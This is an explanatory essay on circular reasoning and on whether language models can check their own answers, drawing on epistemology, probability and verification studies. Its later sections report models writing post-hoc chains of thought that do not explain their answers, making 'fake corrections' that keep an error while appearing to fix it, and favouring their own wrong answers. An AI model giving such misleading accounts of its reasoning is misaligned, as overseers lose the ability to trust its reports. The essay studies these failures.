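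Raymond also has to consider knaves, who always claim to be knights. If the three types are equally common, the answer "yes" raises the probability of a knight and the probability of a knave from 33% to 40% each, and lowers the probability of a fool to 20%. The stranger's expected reliability is still 50%. Reid's point about honesty is therefore correct if liars always claim to be honest, but a careless source might sometimes admit to being careless.

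Barnett uses this result against Keith DeRose's defence of Descartes. DeRose argued that using reason to test itself is worthwhile because the test might have shown that reason is unreliable. Barnett replies that Descartes was worried that a demon had made his reason systematically wrong, and that we would expect reason corrupted in this way to judge itself reliable.

Barnett doesn't extend his diagnosis to our own faculties. He suggests that we may be able to trust perception and reasoning without first having reason to think them reliable, though we can't trust fuel gauges or strangers this way. If so, his view allows us to use those faculties to check themselves, much as Alston thought.

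### When might circularity be harmless?

Michael Bergmann argues that epistemic circularity is malignant when a person seriously doubts or questions the source of a belief, or should do so, and benign otherwise. In his example, a juror doubts whether a witness is trustworthy, but declares the matter settled when another juror mentions having heard the witness say that he is. Bergmann accepts that an epistemically circular belief can't answer doubts about its source. But according to *Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006), he thinks that people seldom have such doubts about their own faculties.

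Roxanne's case tests this distinction because she doesn't doubt her gauge. Bergmann can still call her reasoning malignant if she *should* have questioned the gauge, and she probably should have, since she had no evidence about whether it was reliable. But that answer depends on when someone without evidence should question a source, which Alston and his critics disagreed about.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Alston's claims can be reconciled if circular arguments are bad only as a way to persuade people, since an argument can justify a conclusion without removing doubt about it. This fits the doubting juror, but Roxanne's reasoning still looks bad even though she isn't trying to persuade anyone.

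Persuasion can matter to the person reasoning, too. Lynch and Silva imagine that Susan forms beliefs from her senses in the usual way, while Sally takes every experience to be an illusion produced by a computer simulation. When Susan sees a lake, Sally believes there is no lake. Each can make a track-record argument for her own method. Lynch and Silva think Susan could reasonably become less confident in her senses after she notices this, even if Alston is right that her argument justifies trusting them. If she also accepts Alston's theory, she'll be in the odd position of believing she has justification for a claim she has suspended judgment about.

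A more radical reply is that circularity never explains what is wrong with these arguments. On this view, people work out how reliable they are by adjusting all their beliefs together, in light of all their evidence, until they reach an equilibrium, rather than by reasoning from secure premises to a conclusion. Suppose a woman remembers several recent occasions when she forgot an appointment, and concludes that her memory is getting worse. Her conclusion is sensible, and it would be silly for her to reject it just because the evidence comes from the memory she now doubts.

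This account works well for such cases, where a source provides evidence against itself and people have other beliefs to compare it with. It doesn't have to treat beliefs as justified merely because they are coherent. Susan Haack compares beliefs to the answers in a crossword, which have to fit the clues as well as each other, and experience supplies the clues. Roxanne has no clues about the fuel except the gauge, so a broken gauge would fit her evidence as well as a working one.

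### Investigations that can't fail

Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, identifies a fault in Roxanne's procedure without having to define circularity. He appeals to an old principle: "If an investigation can't undermine a conclusion, it can't support it either." He calls an investigation of a claim p "no-lose" if three conditions hold before it begins:

1. The investigator doesn't have justification for p.
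2. She knows that, when the investigation ends, she won't have justification for believing that p is false.
3. She knows that, if p is true, she will have justification for p when the investigation ends.

In Titelbaum's example, the King of England has heard a rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if he has any, and otherwise to invent convincing ones. The King knows he will hear tales of seduction either way, so it would be absurd if he could learn from them that the rumour was true, even if every tale happened to be true.

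Probability theory leads to the same verdict. If E is a possible result of the investigation, then

Pr(p) = Pr(E) × Pr(p | E) + Pr(not E) × Pr(p | not E)

The present probability of p is a weighted average of its probabilities after each possible result. If E would raise it, the absence of E must lower it. If E is certain to occur, as it is when Roxanne records another correct reading, then Pr(p | E) equals Pr(p), and E doesn't support p. A dipstick could disagree with the gauge, so checking the gauge with one can support p.

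Vogel had considered a similar diagnosis and rejected it. He observed that people know they are conscious, although whatever process produces this belief could never produce the opposite one. Titelbaum replies that this case doesn't meet his first condition, because anyone who can investigate whether she is conscious already has justification for believing that she is.

He finds several ways for a theory of justification to rule out no-lose investigations. One is to deny that people always have justification for what follows from their justified beliefs. Another is to accept Wright's view that people are entitled to trust their most basic sources from the start, without needing evidence that they are reliable. A third is to hold that people can always tell when they lack justification. In that case, if Roxanne's gauge were unreliable, she would notice at the end that her beliefs about the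 fuel were unjustified. Knowing that a reliable gauge would have justified them, she could conclude that hers was unreliable, so the investigation could count against the gauge. Reliabilists usually reject the last two options, so those who also reject the first still face the problem raised by Roxanne's case.

Titelbaum's principle also suggests why a source's own testimony is sometimes worth examining. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* calls it dogmatic to trust a witness just because he says he is reliable, but defends critically examining a rich body of his testimony to judge his reliability. A long account can contradict itself, so its consistency is some evidence in its favour, though a careful liar could also be consistent.

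### A theory that proves its own consistency

Logic has a more exact version of Reid's problem. A theory is inconsistent if its axioms prove both some statement A and its negation, "not A". In ordinary logic, such a theory proves every statement C that it can express, because A implies "A or C", and "A or C" together with "not A" implies C. An inconsistent theory that can express the statement that it is consistent therefore proves that statement too. So a theory's proof of its own consistency shouldn't reassure anyone who doubted the theory.

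Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, applies to theories that include enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. If such a theory is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. Finding such a proof in the theory would therefore show that the theory is inconsistent, whereas the man in Reid's example could be honest when he says he is.

Mathematicians can still prove a theory consistent with assumptions from outside it. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of ordinary arithmetic using a form of induction that arithmetic can't justify. His proof can reassure someone who doubts arithmetic but trusts that form of induction, just as a dipstick can reassure Roxanne if she has reason to trust it.

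## Is it circular to check an answer with premises taken from it?

A check that relies on a premise from a model's answer is circular about that premise and can't catch a mistake in it, though it may still catch mistakes elsewhere in the answer. A check that assumes the answer only to see what would follow isn't circular, because it doesn't rely on the answer being true.

| Check | What it takes from the answer or its working | Wrong answers it can catch | What a pass shows |
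|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the solution | Every step | None | The model can repeat itself |
| Recomputing from an intermediate value | That value, such as 70 litres an hour | Those with a mistake after that value | The later steps follow from the value |
| Looking for contradictions in the solution | Every step | Those where one line conflicts with another | The steps agree with each other |
| Substituting the answer into the original conditions | The answer, as something to test | Those that break a condition | The answer meets the conditions tested |
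| Solving afresh | Nothing until the final comparison | Those that the new attempt doesn't reproduce | Two attempts agree |

### Assuming an answer in order to test it

Check B in the tank problem starts by supposing that the tank fills in 3.43 hours. This may look like begging the question, because it starts from the statement in dispute. But the supposition only serves to work out a consequence, which the check compares with the problem:

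1. If the answer is right, the tank holds 240 litres after 3.43 hours.
2. After 3.43 hours it holds 34 litres.
3. Therefore the answer is wrong.

We can make this argument without claiming that the answer is right. Mathematicians do the same in a proof by contradiction, where they assume a statement to refute it.

A pass is harder to interpret. Only one filling time satisfies the conditions of the tank problem, so an answer that passes Check B must be right if the check contains no mistake. Other problems require more than a number that fits. If the problem is to find the smallest positive number divisible by both 6 and 8, the answer 48 passes both divisions but is wrong, because 24 is smaller and also passes. *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general limit of working backward from an answer. The check can pass even though the solution has missed part of what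 the problem required, such as a complete list of solutions.

Check A uses the figure of 70 litres an hour differently, because it depends on the figure being true. This fits Wright's template for transmission failure. The answer of 3.43 hours entails an average rate of 70 litres an hour, but Check A is evidence for the answer only if that rate is already justified. Check A therefore can't add to the justification for the rate.

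The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls extra justification for a conclusion independent if the same evidence would have justified the conclusion for someone who had no earlier reason to believe it. This condition separates the two checks. Someone given only the tank question and the answer "24 hours", without any working, could run Check B, and a pass would give them a reason to accept the answer. They couldn't run Check A, because they would have no rate to multiply by unless they worked it out from the question, and then they would be solving the problem afresh.

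### What a circular check can still catch

Suppose the model had divided 240 by 70 and written 4.43. Check A would then give about 310 litres instead of 240, and fail. So the check can catch an error in the division, even though it is circular about the rate of 70. If the model only restated its solution, it would copy the wrong quotient.

A search for contradictions also uses only the solution, but it can sometimes expose a mistake about the drain. One wrong solution might describe the drain as removing 30 litres an hour, then add that figure to the inlet's 40. A reader could spot that contradiction without looking at the question. Another solution might treat the second pipe as supplying 30 litres an hour from the start, which would be just as wrong but consistent with every other line.

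*Variation in Verification* (2025), which paired 15 models as solvers with 15 as verifiers, suggests that better models tend to make mistakes that are harder to catch. Weak solvers often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy to reject. Strong solvers tended to carry an early mistake, such as a missed case, consistently through the rest of the solution, and verifiers were more likely to accept the result. Searching for contradictions therefore becomes less useful as models improve, although better models also give fewer wrong answers.

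### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an answer is right after it passes a check. Let p be the probability that it was right beforehand, R the share of right answers that pass, and W the share of wrong answers that pass. Then

P(right | pass) = (p × R) / (p × R + (1 − p) × W)

The same rule is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

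odds after a pass = odds before × R/W

R/W is the likelihood ratio. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and that the ratio limits what one pass can add, however the model produced the answer.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 70% are right. A strong check that passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones would pass 665 right answers and 60 wrong ones. Its likelihood ratio is 4.75, so a pass raises confidence in an answer from 0.70 to about 0.92. A weak check that passes 98% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones would pass 686 right answers and 270 wrong ones. Its likelihood ratio is about 1.09, so a pass raises confidence only to about 0.72.

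Check A would be about this weak if nine in ten wrong answers came from misreading the pipes and the rest from slips in the division. It would pass about 96% of all answers, which would look reassuring. Its rare rejections would still deserve attention. The weak check rejects 44 answers in 1,000, and 30 of them are wrong, so a rejection lowers confidence in an answer from 0.70 to about 0.32.

A check that takes its rate from the solution will miss a wrong rate every time it runs. If the model runs this weak check ten times, and all ten runs pass but depend on the same figure, the nine extra passes add no evidence and confidence should stay at about 0.72. Multiplying the odds by 1.09 for each pass gives a confidence of 0.85, which would be correct if every repeat had a new 10% chance of catching each wrong answer.

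Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, derives a ceiling for such cases. Suppose right answers always pass, and a share b of wrong answers are of a kind that the check never catches. However many times an answer passes, its probability of being right can't exceed

p / (p + (1 − p) × b)

If 70% of answers are right (p = 0.70) and the check can't detect 90% of the wrong ones (b = 0.90), repeating the check can raise accuracy among the accepted answers to at most 0.72. If the check sometimes rejects right answers, repeating it can even lower accuracy, because each round may discard more right answers while the undetectable wrong ones remain.

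Most repeated checks are probably neither completely independent nor completely dependent. Han works through a case in which half the answers are right before checking, each check passes 30% of wrong answers, and the correlation between two checks of the same wrong answer is 0.3. An answer that passes five checks is then 95.3% likely to be right, but treating the checks as independent gives 99.8%, which understates the failure rate about twentyfold. The errors that survive the early checks are mostly the ones the checker tends to miss, so later checks catch a smaller and smaller share of them.

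Real pass rates vary widely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, cites a language model that wrongly accepted 33.6% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its likelihood ratio is about 2.5, so one pass would raise confidence from 0.70 to 0.85. Ten passes of the weak check only appear to raise it that much. The review also cites AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical solutions, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Its ratio is about 30. However, researchers made those wrong answers by corrupting solutions, so the ratio may be lower for mistakes that models make on their own.

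### When the check repeats the mistake

Check B takes only the answer from the solution, but it can still pass a wrong answer. Suppose the model again reads the drain as a second inlet. It then calculates that the two pipes supply 240 litres in 3.43 hours, so the answer passes. The check's premises come from the model's reading of the question, which is wrong in the same way both times.

In shared error, an answer and its check go wrong for the same reason. This differs from premise circularity because the check doesn't depend on the answer for support. But in both cases wrong answers pass, and the likelihood ratio falls towards 1.

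Solving a problem again from scratch doesn't use the first answer, so it can mislead mainly by repeating the same error. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested whether reasoning makes shared errors more common. It ran two sizes of Qwen3 with the reasoning mode on and off, drew eight answers to each problem, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. On MATH-500, the smaller model's wrong answers matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off. The match rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks.

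For example, suppose that a fresh attempt reproduces 95% of right answers, and that it is wrong 80% of the time when the first answer is wrong. If the two answers match 38% of the time when both are wrong, agreement is about 3.1 times as likely when the first answer is right as when it is wrong. If they match 51% of the time, this likelihood ratio drops to about 2.3. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and Althoubi found that the two effects roughly cancelled out when the models chose an answer by majority vote.

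For some questions, a model has little way to check its answer except to solve the problem again. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification Mirage* that substituting a number into an equation is often easier than solving it, but that questions about images don't automatically offer a similar shortcut. To check its claim that a scan shows a problem in the left lung, a model may have to look for the problem again. The researchers had six open models answer questions about medical images and then review their own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. When the researchers hid the first answer and asked again, the new answer repeated the original error, or was compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases.

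Jin and colleagues also had each model judge wrong answers from all six, with the source of each answer hidden. They adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how often the judges accepted each model's wrong answers in general. A model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own.

The adjustment matters because some models' errors are harder for any verifier to detect. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests verifiers on individual steps of difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst at catching errors when it checked its own solutions. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's difficulty may have come partly from how subtle those errors were.

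A broader comparison also points to shared error. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured "verifier gain", the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the solver's accuracy on all answers. In the example above, the strong check would have a gain of 22 percentage points and the weak check 2. Models gained least when they verified their own answers and most when they verified answers from a different model family. The gain shrank as the solver's and verifier's answers became more alike.

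Another reason recent models gained so little from checking themselves, Lu and colleagues suggest, is that their solutions already included checks. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1 to 2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. A separate check of the same kind would find few errors that the earlier one had missed. Both explanations are plausible, and both imply that using a different kind of check would help more than repeating the same one.

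Jin and colleagues tried to give image questions a check more like substituting a solution back into an equation. A model compared its answer with a rival answer and wrote a small question to decide between them. It then answered that question from the image without seeing either candidate, and kept its original answer only if the observation supported it. The model rejected 23.9% of the wrong answers it had previously accepted, but also 12.1% of the right ones. The test was therefore better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, but passing it multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only about 1.16.

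### Backward verification

In *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022) turned substitution into a general procedure for word problems. They treated a candidate answer as given, hid one of the numbers in the question, and asked the model to recover that number.

In the tank problem, the model might read that the drain can empty the tank in X hours and that the tank takes 24 hours to fill with both pipes open. The tank must then gain 10 litres an hour, so the drain removes 30 and X is 8, which matches the question. If the answer being checked is 3.43 hours instead, the tank must gain 70 litres an hour. That is more than the inlet supplies, so no drain could produce it, and the answer fails the check. The procedure assumes the answer but isn't circular, because it compares the result with a number from the question.

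Weng and colleagues sampled five solutions to each problem and rewrote each answer as a statement of fact. They then hid the numbers in the question one at a time, had the model try repeatedly to recover them, and chose the answer that let it do so most often. They hid several numbers because some don't affect the answer. In the tank problem, the pipes would take 24 hours to fill a tank of any size, so nobody could recover the 240-litre capacity from the correct answer.

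Backward verification raised an OpenAI model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 60.8% to 65.1%. Adding it to self-consistency, which samples many solutions and takes the most common answer, raised accuracy only from 78.0% to 78.3%.

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, combined the two methods and called the result FOBAR. They replaced the rewriting step with a fixed sentence that gives the candidate answer and asks for the hidden number. Each candidate gets a forward score F, its share of the votes among sampled solutions, and a backward score B, its share of the successful recoveries. FOBAR chooses the candidate with the highest value of

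√(F × B)

In one of their examples, the model must find the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69. Of 40 solutions, 24 gave the wrong answer, 23, and 16 gave the right one, 21. The researchers then hid the 69 and had the model work it out from each answer. Starting from 21, the model got 69 in all ten attempts, but starting from 23 it got 75 every time. FOBAR therefore chose 21 over the majority answer.

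Such rescues were uncommon. Across six sets of problems, FOBAR's best average accuracy with GPT-3.5-Turbo was 87.0%, compared with 86.0% for majority voting with the same prompts. With GPT-4, FOBAR reached 91.9% and majority voting 91.6%. Backward verification can only choose among the candidates it receives. Of the 505 questions that majority voting got wrong with GPT-3.5-Turbo, 211 had no correct answer among the sampled solutions. FOBAR reduced the other 294 failures to 240.

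Jiang and colleagues also measured how well the backward step distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The models recovered the hidden number about twice as often from a right candidate as from a wrong one. One successful recovery therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2, which would raise confidence from 0.70 to 0.82. This evidence is useful but much weaker than the logic of substitution would suggest, because a model can make mistakes when it works backward.

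This can happen when the model makes the same error in solving and checking. A model that reads the drain as a second inlet will start from 3.43 hours, conclude that the second pipe supplies 30 litres an hour, recover the hidden 8, and accept the wrong answer. If it starts from the correct 24 hours, it will find that the tank gains less water per hour than the first inlet supplies, and reject the answer.

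A right answer may also fail the check because the backward question is harder. *Fill in the Blank* (2023) adapted several sets of word problems and found that models were significantly less accurate at working backward than forward. *ReverseMath* (2026), which creates new problems by hiding numbers in existing ones, screens out reversed problems that have several solutions or give away the hidden number. If the tank problem also mentioned that the drain removes an eighth of a full tank in an hour, a model could recover the 8 whatever candidate answer it was given, and the check would be worthless.

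Most recently, Zou and colleagues tested a broader form of backward verification on 170 competition problems. Their system chooses suitable tests for each answer and uses software for the algebra. They compared it with forward verification, which follows the solution step by step, and with BiVerify, which requires an answer to pass both. Average accuracy across seven model settings rose from 45.6% to 54.4% with backward verification, 61.4% with forward verification and 65.7% with BiVerify.

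These gains were much larger than those from 2022 and 2023, but they depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.4 mini with its reasoning mode off went from 22.9% to 29.4% with backward verification, and to 70.6% with forward verification. DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning on started at 88.8%, reached 89.4% with backward verification, and scored 88.8% again with both. Part of the average gain probably came from giving more steps and a calculator to models that weren't reasoning at length.

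### Does it matter that one model does both jobs?

All these checks might seem circular, since the same model writes the answer, runs the check and reports the result. If we doubt the model's answer about the tank, we seem to have the same reason to doubt what it says about the check.

People can measure how often a check passes right and wrong answers by running it on questions whose answers they already know. The objection would be serious if the only evidence for the check's reliability came from the model, but these measurements provide independent evidence. People can then use Bayes' rule to calculate how confident a pass should make them. A pass from the strong check above raises confidence to 0.92, whichever model runs it.

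This agrees with Barnett's view that a source of uncertain reliability can deserve some confidence without deserving simple belief. The objection would also rule out ordinary human checking. Someone who adds up a bill twice uses the same brain both times, but the second attempt still helps because people seldom make the same random slip twice.

But the reply depends on how good the measurements are. Han argues that the wrong answers used to test a check must be the model's own mistakes, since a verifier that easily catches other errors may miss these. The pass rates may also change on a new kind of question. If nobody knows the answers to the new questions, a long run of passes can't show that the check still works, for the same reason that Roxanne's records couldn't show that her gauge worked.

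The objection is strongest when a mistake comes from a stable misunderstanding. A model that always reads "drain" as "inlet" will accept its wrong answer whether it checks by substitution, by backward verification or by solving the problem again. Han's remedy is to use a different model family, another kind of evidence or an external tool. A different model may still share the misunderstanding. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites an audit in which confident errors recurred across models from different providers. Measuring the water after an hour with both pipes open would reveal the mistake, because the tank would hold 10 litres instead of the 70 that the misreading implies.

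## Do reasoning models test their answers or only confirm them?

Reasoning models spend much of their output checking their answers, and they usually keep the answer they already had. Either the checks miss errors or the answers were already right. To find out which, we need to know how often checking corrects a wrong answer.

### What models do after their first answer

Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight open reasoning models, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The problems came from five mathematics benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, Olympiad Bench and Math500, the easiest of the five. Another language model read each solution line by line and recorded every line that gave an answer or came within one trivial step of giving one. It did not judge whether these candidate answers were right.

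Four people reviewed 426 candidates from 100 solutions and accepted 94% of them. They saw only the lines the model had picked out, so they couldn't tell how many candidates it had missed. But the researchers found the first candidate at similar points in the solutions when they tried a second model and a second set of instructions.

Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The text after the first candidate answer took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of a model's tokens and raised its average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Models also reflected more on easier problems. Magistral-Small gave an average of 9.3 candidate answers per solution on Math500 and 3.9 on AIME 2024, which is harder.

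We should expect mostly confirmations even from a very good check. Qwen3-8B's first answer was right about 81% of the time, and it gave about five candidates per solution. Suppose a model with the same record had a perfect check that immediately corrected every wrong first answer. On 1,000 problems, it would start with 810 right answers and 190 wrong ones. Four reflections would follow each first answer, for a total of 4,000. Of these, 190 would correct an answer and 3,810, or about 95%, would confirm a right one. Real models make fewer corrections than that, but the 90% figure is weak evidence by itself that their checks fail.

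### How many wrong answers survive?

A better measure is the share of wrong first answers that reflection corrects. The table averages Kang and colleagues' accuracy figures over the eight models. The last column is the gain in accuracy divided by the share of first answers that were wrong. This is a net figure, because reflection also changes some right answers to wrong ones.

| Benchmark | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers put right (net) |
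|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 73.8% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.1% | 64.2% | 5% |
| AMC | 88.5% | 89.0% | 5% |
| Olympiad Bench | 69.2% | 75.1% | 19% |
| Math500 | 90.9% | 94.7% | 42% |

Reflection corrected almost none of the wrong answers on the AIME problems, but it seems to have corrected about two in five on Math500. Errors on easy problems may more often be slips that rechecking can catch, whereas errors on hard problems may come from misunderstandings that the model repeats.

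Measurement error may explain part of the difference. AIME answers are whole numbers, but many Math500 answers are fractions or expressions, and a correct candidate recorded in the wrong form could count as wrong. The reviewers rejected about 6% of the candidates, and only 9% of first answers on Math500 were wrong, so recording errors could account for much of the apparent correction of wrong first answers.

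Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) reached a harsher conclusion in *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"). They compared the first complete solution in each chain of thought with the later ones, for five models on AIME 2025 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the first solution was wrong, the later ones were also wrong 92 to 99% of the time. The paper gives a lower range, 75.4 to 82.8%, because its denominator also includes cases where the first solution was right but a later one was wrong.

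Later solutions also replaced right answers with wrong ones more often than the reverse. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, 15.5% of these cases went from right to wrong and 5.4% from wrong to right. Kang and colleagues found that the same model's accuracy on the same problems rose from 67.9% for the first answer to 70.8% for the final one. The two results seem to conflict but may be compatible, because a model can get an alternative solution wrong and still return to its first answer at the end.

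Both studies suggest that reflection seldom corrects a wrong answer to a hard problem. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model confirmed its first answer, because it may have rejected that answer and chosen another wrong one.

### What happens without the checks

When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, which suggests that some later checks help. Stopping early also saved 29.9% of the tokens. They then trained a small model to predict from the question alone whether reflection was likely to help. Allowing up to three candidate answers on those questions reduced the accuracy loss to 2.9 points and still saved 24.5% of the tokens.

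Stopping at the first answer removes every kind of reflection, including attempts to solve the problem another way. *Self-Verification Dilemma* separates these attempts, which it calls "rethinks", from "rechecks" of something already stated in the solution. GPT-5 labeled the steps in solutions by four reasoning models, and reflective steps often made up a third or more of a solution. In Qwen3-8B's solutions, 40 to 58% of the reflective steps were rechecks. Across the benchmarks, about 85 to 95% of rechecks confirmed the earlier statement.

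A person who labelled 1,000 reflective steps by hand found a similar share, with 428 confirmatory rechecks and 54 corrective ones. The labelling rules count any recheck that leaves the result unchanged as confirmatory, so the 85 to 95% also includes rechecks that missed a real error.

The share of corrective rechecks also depends on how the rechecks are selected and labeled. For a later experiment, the researchers collected about 10,000 rechecks from older competition problems and had GPT-5 label each one necessary if it found or corrected an error. About 30% were labeled necessary, at least twice the share of corrective rechecks in the first analysis.

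The researchers then tried to suppress rechecks. Whenever a model began one, their software inserted a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking. This shortened solutions by 11 to 13% and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points in the three models they tested. So some rechecks were useful, even though most changed nothing. A check that finds an error only one time in ten can still be worth making if it takes little compute.

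Next, they suppressed a recheck only if more than 80% of the 30 most similar rechecks in their collection had been unnecessary. Solutions became 8 to 9% shorter, and average accuracy rose by about half a point in two models and fell by 0.9 points in the third. Changes on individual benchmarks were larger. QwQ-32B gained 4.2 points on AIME 2024 and lost 2.9 on AIME 2025, so the small average improvements may be due to chance.

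Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, found a simpler sign that a check may be unnecessary. They had a small reasoning model solve 500 problems and used a larger model to find "self-affirmation reflections", redundant steps that affirm what came before. The larger model's labels were right 80.6% of the time on a sample the researchers had labelled by hand.

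Many reflections begin with the word "Wait". The model usually gave "Wait" a lower probability before reflections that affirmed the earlier text than before other reflections. At those points, it was often about as likely to continue with the solution as to write "Wait", so whether it checked was partly due to chance.

Liu and colleagues therefore blocked "wait" whenever its probability fell below a threshold. This shortened the outputs of five models by 8.4 to 18.7% and changed average accuracy by less than one point. Those figures use whichever of five thresholds worked best for each model. Blocking the word more aggressively often lowered accuracy, especially on hard problems. At the highest threshold, a 32-billion-parameter model's score fell from 70.4% to 66.3% on AIME 2024 but rose slightly on GSM8K's school problems.

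Jiang and colleagues went furthest, with a method that discards later solutions once the model's answer seems stable. Token use fell by 37.7 to 70.4% and accuracy rose by 0.3 to 5.6 percentage points. But the method also steers the model away from likely errors in its first solution, so the accuracy gain may not come from discarding later ones. The largest gain, on AIME 2024, was five more correct answers in 90 attempts.

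These experiments suggest that models could skip many, but not all, of their checks with little loss. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and most are small, so stronger models may make better use of their checks.

### What models learn from reflections

Reasoning models learn partly from examples of long solutions, many of which contain repeated checks. To test what such examples teach, Kang and colleagues took solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that ended with the right answer and had stated it more than six times. They cut each solution after one of its first six candidate answers and had the model that wrote it produce a final response from there. Fewer than 0.5% of these responses gave a different answer from the last candidate before the cut.

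This produced six sets of training data for each source model. Each set contained 28 million tokens, so the sets with more reflection covered fewer problems. Sets cut at the first candidate covered 6,754 problems, while those cut at the sixth covered 3,405. The researchers used the sets to train two non-reasoning models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The examples with the most reflection worked better despite covering half as many problems. With Qwen3-8B's solutions, average accuracy was 4.05 points higher than with the shortest examples, with 3.75 points coming from the first answer and only 0.3 from later corrections. With DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the first answer accounted for 2.65 points and later corrections for 1.15.

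So the models had become better at solving problems but only slightly better at correcting their mistakes. Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated reflections expose a model to several approaches to the same problem. A training example in which a second method confirms the answer may be useful even though the check found no mistake.

All the examples in that experiment reached the right answer many times, so they may have contained few corrections to learn from. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with about 6,000 problems, each with one solution that corrected a wrong answer and another that only confirmed right ones. They varied the share of correcting solutions from 0 to 100%. This made no consistent difference to the models' accuracy or their ability to recover from a wrong answer. After a wrong candidate answer, the trained models' next one was right between 3.6% and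 5.9% of the time, with no upward trend as the share of correcting solutions rose.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers to practice problems, had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after this training. The first answer improved by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger one, while reflection's contribution grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

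### Where the checks get their premises

None of these studies directly measured which statements a check relied on. Kang and colleagues compared successive answers, and the other researchers classified reflections mainly by their outcomes. If a model solved the tank problem correctly, Check A and Check B would both count as confirmatory rechecks.

Two examples in *Self-Verification Dilemma* show why it can matter whether a model recomputes a figure or copies it. Both come from solutions to a problem about how many whole numbers up to 2003 share no factor with a certain larger number. One step is to count the numbers divisible by both 3 and 23. In the first example, the model divides 2003 by 69 again and gets 29, which would reveal an error in its earlier count. In the second, it writes "29" again, adds it to other counts from the solution, and declares the total correct. That check could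 catch an error in the addition, but not in the counts. The study's labels don't distinguish between the two kinds of check.

Jiang and colleagues came closest to observing a model that keeps relying on a mistaken premise. They took errors from early in Qwen3-8B's chains of thought and inserted prompts to tell the model that something was wrong. The model sometimes found and repaired the error, and sometimes refused to. In the remaining cases it made what they call a "fake correction", changing the text but continuing to reason from the original error. In the tank problem, a model might write that the second pipe is a drain, then keep using 70 litres an hour.

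During the first solution, 67.1% of the responses were true corrections and 32.4% were fake corrections. During later solutions, 64.2% were fake corrections, 31.1% were refusals, and fewer than 5% repaired the error. So a model that has already built a solution on a mistake may fail to remove the mistake even when told there is one. Because the researchers supplied the prompts, the experiment can't show how often the model's own checks rely on its earlier errors.

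The same study traced how errors lead to other errors, using a language model to label which earlier error, if any, had caused each later one. The researchers then corrected errors by hand and let the reasoning continue. Correcting the original error greatly slowed the spread, but when they corrected only later errors, the original could still cause more. Check A has a similar limit, since it can fix a bad division but leaves the wrong rate in place. The causal links depend on a language model's judgement, though, and may not match what happened inside the model that solved the problem.

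### Reasoning written to fit an answer

A check can also be worthless because the model settled on its verdict before writing the check. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* calls reasoning "post-hoc" if a model produces it after the conclusion is guaranteed. The researchers tested for this by cutting chains of thought short or adding mistakes to them. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the reasoning. Models relied on their written reasoning much more for some tasks than for others.

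More recently, *Inducing Post-Hoc Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* reports evidence of post-hoc reasoning in the internal activity of three model families. Just after a model reads each option in a multiple-choice question, its internal activity already indicates whether it takes that option to be correct.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the problem in ordinary questions, without planting hints or errors. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions that make the same comparison in opposite orders, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. The correct answer is "yes" for exactly one question in each pair. If a model consistently answers "yes" to both or "no" to both, its stated reasons can't fully explain its answers.

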